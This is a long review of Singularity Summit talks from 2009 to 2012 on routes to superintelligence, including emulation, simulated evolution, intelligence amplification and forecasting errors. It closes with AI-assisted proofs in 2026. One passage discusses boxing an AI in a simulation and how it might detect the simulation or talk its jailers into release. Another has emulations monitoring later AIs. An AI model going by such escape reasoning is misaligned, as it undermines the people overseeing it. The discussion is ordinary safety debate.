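In her opening talk, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, which also survives in a rough transcript, Salamon gave little weight to how the first machine mind would arise. She thought it very unlikely that the human brain, with its accidental "spaghetti code", was the best possible design. She cared more about how easy a digital mind is to change. Its owners could give it five times the hardware and perhaps run it five times as fast. If it could run on an ordinary computer, they could make billions of copies. They could also test an edit to it in minutes, whereas raising and educating a child takes twenty years. An emulation could therefore start an intelligence explosion just as easily as any other AI. Salamon argued that the explosion would probably kill everyone unless somebody had carefully designed the goals of the mind that started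 it.

David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind then at the Australian National University, that afternoon ranked four ways to make intelligence that keeps growing. Wood (2009) noted in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* that Chalmers called direct programming "really hard", learning "still hard" and brain emulation "not extendible", and said simulated evolution was "where my money is".

Chalmers explained the word "extendible" in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the paper that grew out of the talk. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. A method is extendible if people can easily improve it and the improvements produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction makes human-level minds but isn't obviously extendible, because improving the process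 of conception does not produce more intelligent children. Emulation has the same problem, because once a copy behaves like the original, copying more accurately does not make it more intelligent. A program, a learning algorithm or an artificial evolutionary process can nearly always be improved.

Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) reported that Chalmers rejected emulation as the path to superintelligent AI. That is accurate, but he relied on emulation earlier in his argument as a reason to think that AI is possible at all. He argued that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would count as AI. He also accepted that emulated brains might speed up the search for an extendible method, by running on faster hardware or by teaching researchers how thinking works. His view was quite close to Salamon's, since both thought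 that emulation could reach the human level and that going further would require something else, whether editing or a new design.

Chalmers judged brain enhancement similarly. As long as an enhanced person keeps a biological core, that core limits how fast the person can think, so enhancement is "at best a first stage". This is a problem for Kurzweil's merger unless, as he said in his 2009 talk, more and more of a person's thinking moves into the artificial part.

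Chalmers was more open in the paper than in the talk about which route would win, and ruled out none except, probably, direct programming. That was wise, because the most capable systems since then have come from machine learning, which he had called "still hard". Neither evolution nor emulation played much part. He also wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, because the bottleneck was software and nobody had come close to the right algorithms.

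Chalmers favoured simulated evolution partly because he thought it the safest route. People would breed AI inside a virtual world and let in no information about our world, so that the AI could not learn enough about its makers to manipulate them. In the comments under Wood's post, one reader objected that a simulation rich enough to grow an AI would need constant maintenance from outside, and that ordinary software can often detect when it is running in a simulated computer. Another pointed out that a simulation is useless if nobody learns anything from it. Vinge's prisoner can talk his way past his much slower jailers as long as they listen to him.

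Chalmers placed uploading after superintelligence, as a way for people to keep up with it. He recommended replacing neurons with digital equivalents one at a time while the person stayed awake. He told the audience that uploading was "going to suck" if an upload turned out to have no consciousness.

### Emulation as the safer way in

Participants in a workshop at the summit also took an informal poll. Salamon reports in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, an abstract for an AGI conference, that the vast majority thought emulation would allow a safer entry to AGI. She does not say how many people voted, and people who attend a workshop at such a summit are not a neutral sample, so her own reasons are more useful than the poll.

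Psychologists already know a good deal about people, so the builders could choose whom to emulate and design institutions that give emulations good incentives. Large numbers of fast emulations could monitor later, less human AIs. Emulated researchers would also do much more thinking for a given amount of computing, so they could work out a theory of safe AI before anyone built an AI by brute force.

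The abstract lists no reasons against, but the summit talks contain several. Emulations can be copied quickly, which makes them good guards but also a likely start for the explosion Salamon feared. Sandberg raised the problem of whose brain to copy. Popular Science reported his warning that if one volunteer's brain became the basis of all later AI, that person's quirks could become permanent. The psychologist Gary Marcus told Zimmer that the knowledge gained from emulation might let people build a machine that expands its own intelligence without our help. Marcus's objection seems the most serious, because researchers have to learn a great deal about how brains work before they can emulate one, and somebody could use that knowledge to build an AI without the human character on which Salamon's first reason depends.

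### Light, electrodes and water jets

Ed Boyden of MIT talked about controlling neurons in a living brain. A pulse of current from an electrode affects every neuron nearby. Boyden's method, now called optogenetics, uses light instead. Some algae have a protein that lets charged particles into the cell when blue light strikes it. Boyden and his colleagues put the gene for this protein into a harmless virus and infected neurons with it. The neurons then made the protein and fired whenever blue light reached them. Other proteins let light silence a neuron, in one case blocking 99.9% of its spikes. By adding genetic switches, the researchers could make only one type of cell respond.

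His most striking result involved blind mice whose retinas no longer had working light receptors. After an injection of the virus, the mice swam to a lit platform in a water maze almost as often as healthy mice did, Zimmer reported. In 2021 researchers in Paris and Basel described a blind man who, after a similar injection, could locate objects on a table while wearing goggles that turned the scene into pulses of light.

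Boyden said his work could lead to enhancement. The New Atlantis reported that he said most treatments for brain disorders could also improve memory or calmness in healthy people. Near the end of the talk he proposed "brain coprocessors", devices that would read the brain's activity and respond to it. But he told Zimmer that he did not expect healthy people to have such surgery "for a long time to come", and he never presented the method as a route to superintelligence.

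A month before the summit, Boyden had even published a reason to doubt that route. In *The Singularity and the Fixed Point* (MIT Technology Review, 2009), he argued that a chain of ever-smarter machines needs motivation as well as intelligence. A brilliant machine might reflect that the sun will eventually burn out and decide to play video games. If each generation invents more absorbing entertainment, the process could settle at what mathematicians call a fixed point, where another step changes nothing. The argument works better for people than for machines, since Omohundro had given reasons to think that an AI with almost any goal would try to become more capable, but it does identify a way for intelligence amplification to fail.

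At the 2010 summit, Steve Mann of the University of Toronto showed the hydraulophone, an instrument that people play by putting their fingers over small jets of water. People often called Mann the world's first cyborg because he had worn computers for about thirty years. According to University of Toronto Engineering, he told the audience that his group tried to make such interfaces "as addictive as possible". Mann's devices made computers part of everyday perception, but the university's report does not connect them with superintelligence.

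Brian Litt, a neurologist at the University of Pennsylvania who studied epilepsy, spoke about brain–machine interfaces at the same summit. Earlier in 2010, he and his colleagues had described very thin electrodes on a film of silk. Once in place, the silk dissolves and the electrodes wrap closely around the folds of the brain. Stiff electrodes, by contrast, damage tissue, and the brain covers them with scar cells until they stop working.

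In 2010 a surgeon could give one patient only a few dozen recording electrodes. The implant that Neuralink began testing in people in 2024 has 1,024 electrodes, and twelve people had received it by September 2025. Its first user could control a cursor at about 8 bits per second, far below the 100 that Vinge thought would help stroke patients. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported an implant that turned a paralysed man's attempts to speak into text with about 97% accuracy. These are large gains for people who cannot move or talk, but they restore abilities that most people already have and are still a long way from the merger that Kurzweil forecast.

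### Taking the algorithms and leaving the wiring

Kurzweil called his 2010 talk "The Mind and How to Build One". At the time he expected scientists to reverse-engineer the brain in about two decades, and he supported the date with a calculation. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, which compress to perhaps 50 million. If half of those concern the brain, its design takes up 25 million bytes, or about a million lines of code. The biologist PZ Myers replied that the genome is a list of proteins rather than a blueprint, and that the brain comes from their interactions in a growing embryo, which nobody can work out from the list. Myers was right that a short description need not be easy to decode. But Kurzweil had a point about size, because the programs that train modern language models are also short, and nearly all the information in the models comes from their training data.

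The same summit included a debate on whether scientists would soon realistically emulate biological systems. SmartData Collective published an attendee's account. Dennis Bray, a Cambridge biologist, spent half an hour on how a single cell works and how much about it remained unknown. He then asked how anyone could model a machine on the brain, which has 100 billion neurons and countless connections that are also poorly understood. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute showed a simulation of one synapse releasing its chemical signal. He agreed that the brain is complex but expected growing computer power to overcome this. He also argued that an incomplete model is useful because scientists can learn from its failures what to look for next.

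Bray's and Sejnowski's writings suggest that the debate over copying the brain mattered less to AI than it seemed. In *Brain vs. Machine* (2011), Bray distinguished copying brain tissue from matching what brains do, and saw "every reason to be optimistic" about the latter. Sejnowski wrote in *Scientific American* that building a whole cat or human brain might be neither necessary nor desirable, and that engineers could apply the brain's computational principles to things like wireless networks.

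Demis Hassabis turned that idea into a plan for AGI. A former chess prodigy and video-game designer, he had taken a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience because he thought it "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint". On stage in August 2010, he paused before saying "AGI", as if he had only just realised what he was announcing, according to Journal of Petroleum Technology's *DeepMind and Google*.

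Hassabis had explained his position two days earlier, in an interview for The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010). He studied the brain at the level of systems, asking which algorithms it uses to solve a problem and setting aside how spiking neurons, synapses and chemicals carry them out. He was most interested in how the brain gets from perception to concepts, such as from seeing an image to knowing what a city is or how heavy something looks. No machine-learning method of the time did this well. His group at University College London was studying the problem with brain scans and single-cell recordings, and planned to build whatever it found into an AGI.

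Hassabis argued that an AGI did not have to work the way the brain does, because engineers can use silicon, while evolution had to build with living cells. He therefore ruled out emulation, including IBM's SyNAPSE project and Markram's Blue Brain. "We are at least 50 years away" from AGI by that method, he said, which would mean 2060 at the earliest. As an example of the approach he preferred, he named HMAX, an object-recognition program that Tomaso Poggio's group at MIT had based on the visual system.

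Dileep George made a similar argument in 2011 in his talk "From Planes to Brains: Building AI the Wright Way". He had left Numenta to co-found Vicarious. The comparison with flight was popular at the summits. Early aviators studied birds, and the airplane that worked used the same principles without flapping. Vicarious later built a vision system modelled on the cortex that could read the distorted letters websites use to keep out bots. The system never matched the success of larger, less brain-like networks. Alphabet bought Vicarious in 2022, and George joined Hassabis's company.

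Hassabis had founded that company, DeepMind, in 2010, and Google bought it four years later. He was right about what to avoid, since the leading AI systems were not built from brain scans. His idea of what to copy has done less well. DeepMind's first famous program, which learned to play Atari games, did store past experiences and replay them during training, a method its designers compared to replay in the hippocampus. But the step from perception to concepts came largely from training huge networks on text and images, without anyone first discovering how the brain does it.

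At Stanford in June 2026, Hassabis recalled pitching DeepMind to investors as a plan to solve intelligence and then "use it to solve everything else". McDowell (2026) reported him saying that the broad arcs of the plan had gone "unbelievably well". He now expects AGI around 2030, thirty years before the earliest date he gave for reaching it by modelling the brain in detail. He says the abilities still missing include continual learning and parts of memory (memory was the subject of his doctorate).

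## 2012: humans plus the internet, emulated workers, and a check on the forecasts

At the last summit, in San Francisco in October 2012, Vinge asked which of the routes he had listed in 1993 would come first. In *Who's Afraid of First Movers?*, Vinge (2012) counted five routes but discussed four. The fifth was presumably biological improvement of the intellect, which was on the 1993 list. Robin Hanson and Stuart Armstrong spoke earlier the same day, and transcripts of all three talks survive.

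### Vinge's four routes

Vinge began with "classical" AI, which he thought was going very well. He expected more events like IBM's Watson beating human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, each covering another part of being a person.

Vinge also put Kurzweil's latest project under this heading. Kurzweil's talk shared its title with his new book, *How to Create a Mind*, in which he argues that the neocortex consists of about 300 million pattern recognisers arranged in a hierarchy, and that software could work the same way. WBUR (2012) summed up his forecast as AI that would emulate and even surpass human abilities. That autumn, *Kurzweil at Techonomy* (2012) still introduced him as the man who predicted the merging of humans and computers. The two descriptions are compatible, since people could merge with a machine once it was built. But Vinge's label was right for the project,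 which borrowed a method from brains in general rather than copying a particular person's brain. Google hired Kurzweil two months after the talk to work on machine learning and language.

Vinge described intelligence amplification using a division of labour he took from the novelist David Brin, in which machines supply the processing power and humans supply what they have always been best at, "wanting things". He hoped for interfaces as quick as a person's own memory, so that someone who knew little about cinema could answer questions about it like an expert. He had also long wanted chess tournaments open to any mix of people and computers, and was pleased that they now existed. In 2005 two amateurs with three computers won such a tournament against grandmasters, but chess programs have since improved so much that a human partner now adds little, which makes chess a discouraging example for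 intelligence amplification.

In digital Gaia, the microprocessor in each everyday object would identify itself, determine its location, and communicate with others a few metres away, and through them with the rest. Vinge thought the world was about 5% of the way there. He said that with enough of these devices, reality would "wake up" and then be about as stable as the financial markets. This route scared him the most, but it has produced the least since. Objects with chips in them have multiplied, but the most capable AI runs in data centres.

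### Humans plus the internet

Vinge admitted that he used to look down on crowdsourcing, because human biology offers little room for improvement. He changed his mind because the world already had seven billion "machines" that could pass the Turing test, namely people, and hundreds of millions of them were online. In Foldit, an online game about folding proteins, a few players with no training in biology were better at it than molecular biologists. Volunteers on some astronomy projects finished in 100 hours what the organisers had expected to take a year.

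He therefore saw a "good chance" that humans plus the internet would be the first superhuman intelligence. He also thought it would be safe. First movers in evolution have done terrible things to potential competitors, but people can't resist tinkering with their machines and so would not wipe them out. Because this intelligence would be "profoundly human", it could also guide the development of the others.

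An audience member asked how the crowd would do this in practice. Vinge said he was tempted not to answer, because the difficulty of the question was one reason to want a group mind. He then suggested that a group mind could examine more possibilities and more ways of reducing the risks, which describes what he hoped it would do more than how it would work. In his notes for an earlier talk, Vinge (2010) had also pointed out that the network can include only a few billion people, while its machine side has much more room to grow. If so, people would do a shrinking share of the thinking and might not stay in charge.

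Vinge had ranked the routes differently before. In 1993 he thought the internet might bring on the singularity before anything else, but in a later talk, summarised by Brand in *Non-Singularity scenarios*, he expected AIs to drive the transition. According to Orban (2024), in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he warned in a 2008 interview that suppressing research could push it into places that are harder to control, and wanted humanity's collective wisdom to steer the transition instead.

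Vinge also opened the 2008 summit, in a conversation with Bob Pisani of CNBC. Modha (2008), in *Singularity Summit 2008*, called it the highlight of the day, and the best written account is the attendee's post *The singularity will go mainstream*. Vinge told Pisani that hundreds of thousands of people were bringing the singularity closer, mostly without realising it, because each small improvement in their own field was worth making on its own. He also said that "classic trendline analysis is seriously doomed" and that planners should compare scenarios. If he was right about these people, a ban on projects that aim at superintelligence would miss much of the work that leads to it.

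The entrepreneur Nova Spivack gave a talk at the same summit called "Collective intelligence and the emerging global brain". MIRI links only to audio of it, but Spivack explained his views elsewhere. In *Minding the Planet*, an essay about the Semantic Web (a plan to label information online so that software can interpret it), he recalls trying to write a book in the late 1980s about how the internet would allow higher forms of collective intelligence to evolve. In *Consciousness and Technology* (Van Nuys, 2008), an interview conducted six days after the summit, he said that AI programs only simulate intelligence, because they work with symbols far removed from any physical medium, whereas everything a brain thinks is tied directly to its matter. That belief would give him a good reason to want people inside the global brain.

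Later events favoured AI over the crowd. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments, a task similar to the one Foldit's players had excelled at. Language models learned from ordinary text, mostly without the labels of the Semantic Web. People on the internet made these models possible by writing much of that text, but the finished models can run without them.

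### Hanson's emulated workers

Asked about uploading, Vinge said that a perfect brain scan would need breakthroughs radically different from anything in sight. He thought a fake would be easier. If engineers had an AI that could pass a demanding Turing test, they could give it a person's biography and fool it into believing it was that person's upload. It would probably convince many humans too. In Vinge's version, these imitation uploads arrive soon after AGI and depend on it, whereas Sandberg had hoped that emulation would succeed independently of AGI.

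In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012), an economist at George Mason University, wanted to apply standard economics to a world that already had emulations. He said that emulation needs fast parallel computers, finely detailed brain scans, and a model of how each type of brain cell responds to its inputs. These three technologies match the steps of Sandberg's roadmap. He set aside whether an emulation would be conscious, whether it would be the same person as the one scanned, and when anyone could build one.

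Most of Hanson's conclusions follow from cheap copying, which Salamon had also stressed in 2009. A firm could train one emulation and make a million copies. Growth is limited today because factories can produce machines quickly but not the people to use them. Hanson argued that if factories could also produce the workers, the economy might double every month, every week or even faster, instead of about every 15 years.

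An economy that doubles every 15 years grows by about 4.7% a year. If it doubled every month, it would be 4,096 times larger after a year, and if it doubled every week, it would be more than four million billion times larger. An economy growing that fast would soon run short of matter and energy, as Hawkins had said of exponential growth in general. A questioner worried that such rapid change would tear society apart. Hanson replied that the economy can grow only as fast as people adapt, and that farmers, whose economy doubled every thousand years, might have thought our own pace impossible. This is a fair answer to the worry about society, but it doesn't address the physical limit.

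Wages would fall to the cost of running a copy, too little for a human to live on. People who owned land or shares would do very well, because their investments would grow with the economy. Hanson compared them to today's retirees. He argued that people don't kill retirees for their savings partly because attacking their property would threaten the institutions everyone else relies on. He did not say what would happen to people who owned nothing.

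Emulations could also run at different speeds, and Hanson assumed that the cost would rise in proportion. One running 16 times faster than a human would experience a year in about 23 days. A human barely notices a delay of a tenth of a second, but the equivalent for this emulation is about six thousandths of a second, long enough for light to travel roughly 940 kilometres and back. Hanson therefore said that it could hold a comfortable virtual meeting with anyone within about 1,000 kilometres. At 256 times human speed, the limit would be 60 kilometres. He expected the fastest emulations, who would usually be the bosses, to crowd into the centres of a few large cities for this reason.

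One of his stranger examples was a plumber who works two hours a day. Each morning a thousand copies of the plumber go out to a thousand two-hour jobs, and afterwards all but one of them end. The remaining copy remembers a life of leisure, although the copies together do 2,000 hours of plumbing each day.

None of this is an argument that emulation will come first, but Hanson went further in a lecture in Washington two months later. The lecture's announcement, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Hanson, 2012), calls emulation "a good guess" for the source of the next great economic transition, within roughly a century. He extrapolated the timing and the growth rate from the arrival of humans, farming and industry, which is a small sample.

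Much of Hanson's economics doesn't require emulation. He derived the falling wages and rapid growth from "robots in general", meaning any machine that can replace people in most jobs and that a factory can copy. AI built from scratch would qualify. His social predictions, such as workers who gossip, fall in love and remember being human, do require emulation.

### Mitchell's barrier of meaning

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University, used her talk "AI and the Barrier of Meaning" to question whether AI was as close to human thought as its successes suggested. She had written her doctorate under Hofstadter, on a program that makes analogies. The journalist Wendy Grossman described the talk in *Finding the gorilla* (2012). Mitchell argued that analogy is central to human intelligence, giving as examples Darwin's comparison of evolution with economic competition and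 von Neumann's of the brain with a computer. She also showed a clip of Watson asking for the *Jeopardy!* category "Chicks dig me", unable to see the joke that was clear to the audience.

In *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*, Mitchell (2020) still thought AI had not crossed this barrier. The article reports on a workshop she helped organise, whose participants linked understanding to an intuitive grasp of objects and other minds, models of cause and effect, and the ability to apply an idea in a new situation. AI systems of the time could fail when their input differed even slightly from their training data. They also scored well on some language tests by exploiting accidental patterns in the questions, which one participant called "cheap tricks". But the participants could not define understanding or agree on how to tell whether a machine has it.

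Vinge's talk contains a possible reply. He said that when an inventor finally does what the experts called impossible, some of them will say, "Yeah, but that's cheating." Their objection may have been correct but not apply to the method that worked. Similarly, Mitchell could be right that machines lack humanlike understanding, but they might reach superintelligence without it. Her objection is stronger as a prediction that such machines will fail on problems unlike those they trained on. In mathematics, at least, the results of 2026 count against that prediction, because the answers weren't in any training data.

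### Armstrong's check on the forecasts

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong (2012), of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined predictions about AGI made since the 1950s. He used a database of 257 predictions that researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected, 95 of which gave a date. He reduced each dated prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. He told the audience that this was somewhat subjective and invited them to try it themselves.

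About a third of the predictions put AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever the forecaster was writing. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala 2012), the paper behind the talk, gives the usual explanation that AGI at this distance is close enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant but too far off to embarrass the researcher during their career. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Another theory, that people expect AGI just in time to save them from death, fit the data poorly, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

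Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 was 23 years away at the first summit, so it fits the popular range. But he has kept that date as it has approached, so he at least has not kept predicting that AGI is twenty years off.

Armstrong also said there was no evidence that experts had any advantage. "Your guess is probably as good as an expert's, which is bad," he told the audience. The comparison turned out to contain a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The column that Armstrong used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Kurzweil, Brooks and Good therefore appeared on both sides. Armstrong then redid the analysis by type of forecaster:

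| Forecasters | AGI 10–25 years ahead | AGI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

So the groups did differ, although the data are sparse. People who expect AGI soon are probably more likely to work on it, so AGI researchers could be more optimistic without being better informed. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but defended the broader conclusion that experts are poor at predicting when AGI will arrive. Experts disagree widely, and many of their past predictions have failed. Research on expertise also suggests that people need feedback to become good at a task, and nobody had yet seen an AGI arrive.

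Armstrong blamed the bad forecasts on people confusing "grind" with "insight". Grind is work that will succeed if enough people do it for long enough, like making the next Michael Bay film, and past projects show roughly how long it takes. Insight requires an idea that nobody has had yet. As an example, he asked whether anyone could guess when somebody would solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He complained that many forecasters treat AGI as grind when they work out when computers will match the brain and stop there, which is also the gap in Kurzweil's curves.

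The criticism was fair in 2012, but grind has since produced more progress than he allowed for. New ideas mattered, including the network design behind modern language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. After that, much of the progress came from training larger networks on more data with more computing power.

Armstrong considered emulation the best case for a forecast based on grind, because researchers can break it into steps and measure progress on each. Yet when Sandberg simulated three scenarios, the possible dates were spread over the whole century. Armstrong concluded that forecasts for other kinds of AI should be at least as uncertain. Vinge said later that day that scanning needed radical breakthroughs, so he presumably would not have called emulation grind.

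When an audience member asked whether more uncertainty meant expecting AGI later, Armstrong replied that it could also come sooner, and gave an 80% chance that it would arrive in 5 to 100 years. Grossman's column presents this as an 80% consensus among forecasters, but the transcript shows that it was Armstrong's personal estimate. The range runs from 2017 to 2112, which is so wide that the estimate is hard to disprove or use.

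### Two proofs from 2026

Fourteen years after Armstrong's talk, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found "working with Claude", the company's AI (Harrison Dupré, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, 2026). The proof is more than 250,000 pages long. According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), humans cannot read it because Alpöge released it as code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The community that maintains Lean certified the proof the next day.

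In September, OpenAI had published a solution to another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. It proved that the equations can "blow up", giving infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that month, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, they did a century of continuous work in less than four days. Hanson's plumber worked in much the same way, but these agents were not emulations of a human brain.

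The two proofs give some idea of how much a human partner still adds. Alpöge's work began as intelligence amplification in Vinge's sense, with a person at the centre who supplied the goal and guided the approach. But in remarks that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, Alpöge said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". OpenAI's result looks closer to standalone AI, although people still chose the problem and set up the agents.

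A dispute over credit makes the Navier–Stokes case less clear. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, the agents started from an idea that people working with AI had already found. In November he and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the equations can blow up without any outside force. So people guiding AI were still producing first-rate results two months after the agents' success, and amplification had not become pointless. But all this work used AI built from scratch and required no implants or copied brains.

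The proofs also blur Armstrong's distinction, because a company that can run 10,000 agents can put an enormous amount of grind into looking for an insight. But it is still hard to predict when an insight will come. The second example in Armstrong and Sotala's paper was P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It was still open at the start of December 2026. The week before, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had written that he felt a proof was "not far", while his colleague Lance Fortnow did not expect to see one in his lifetime.
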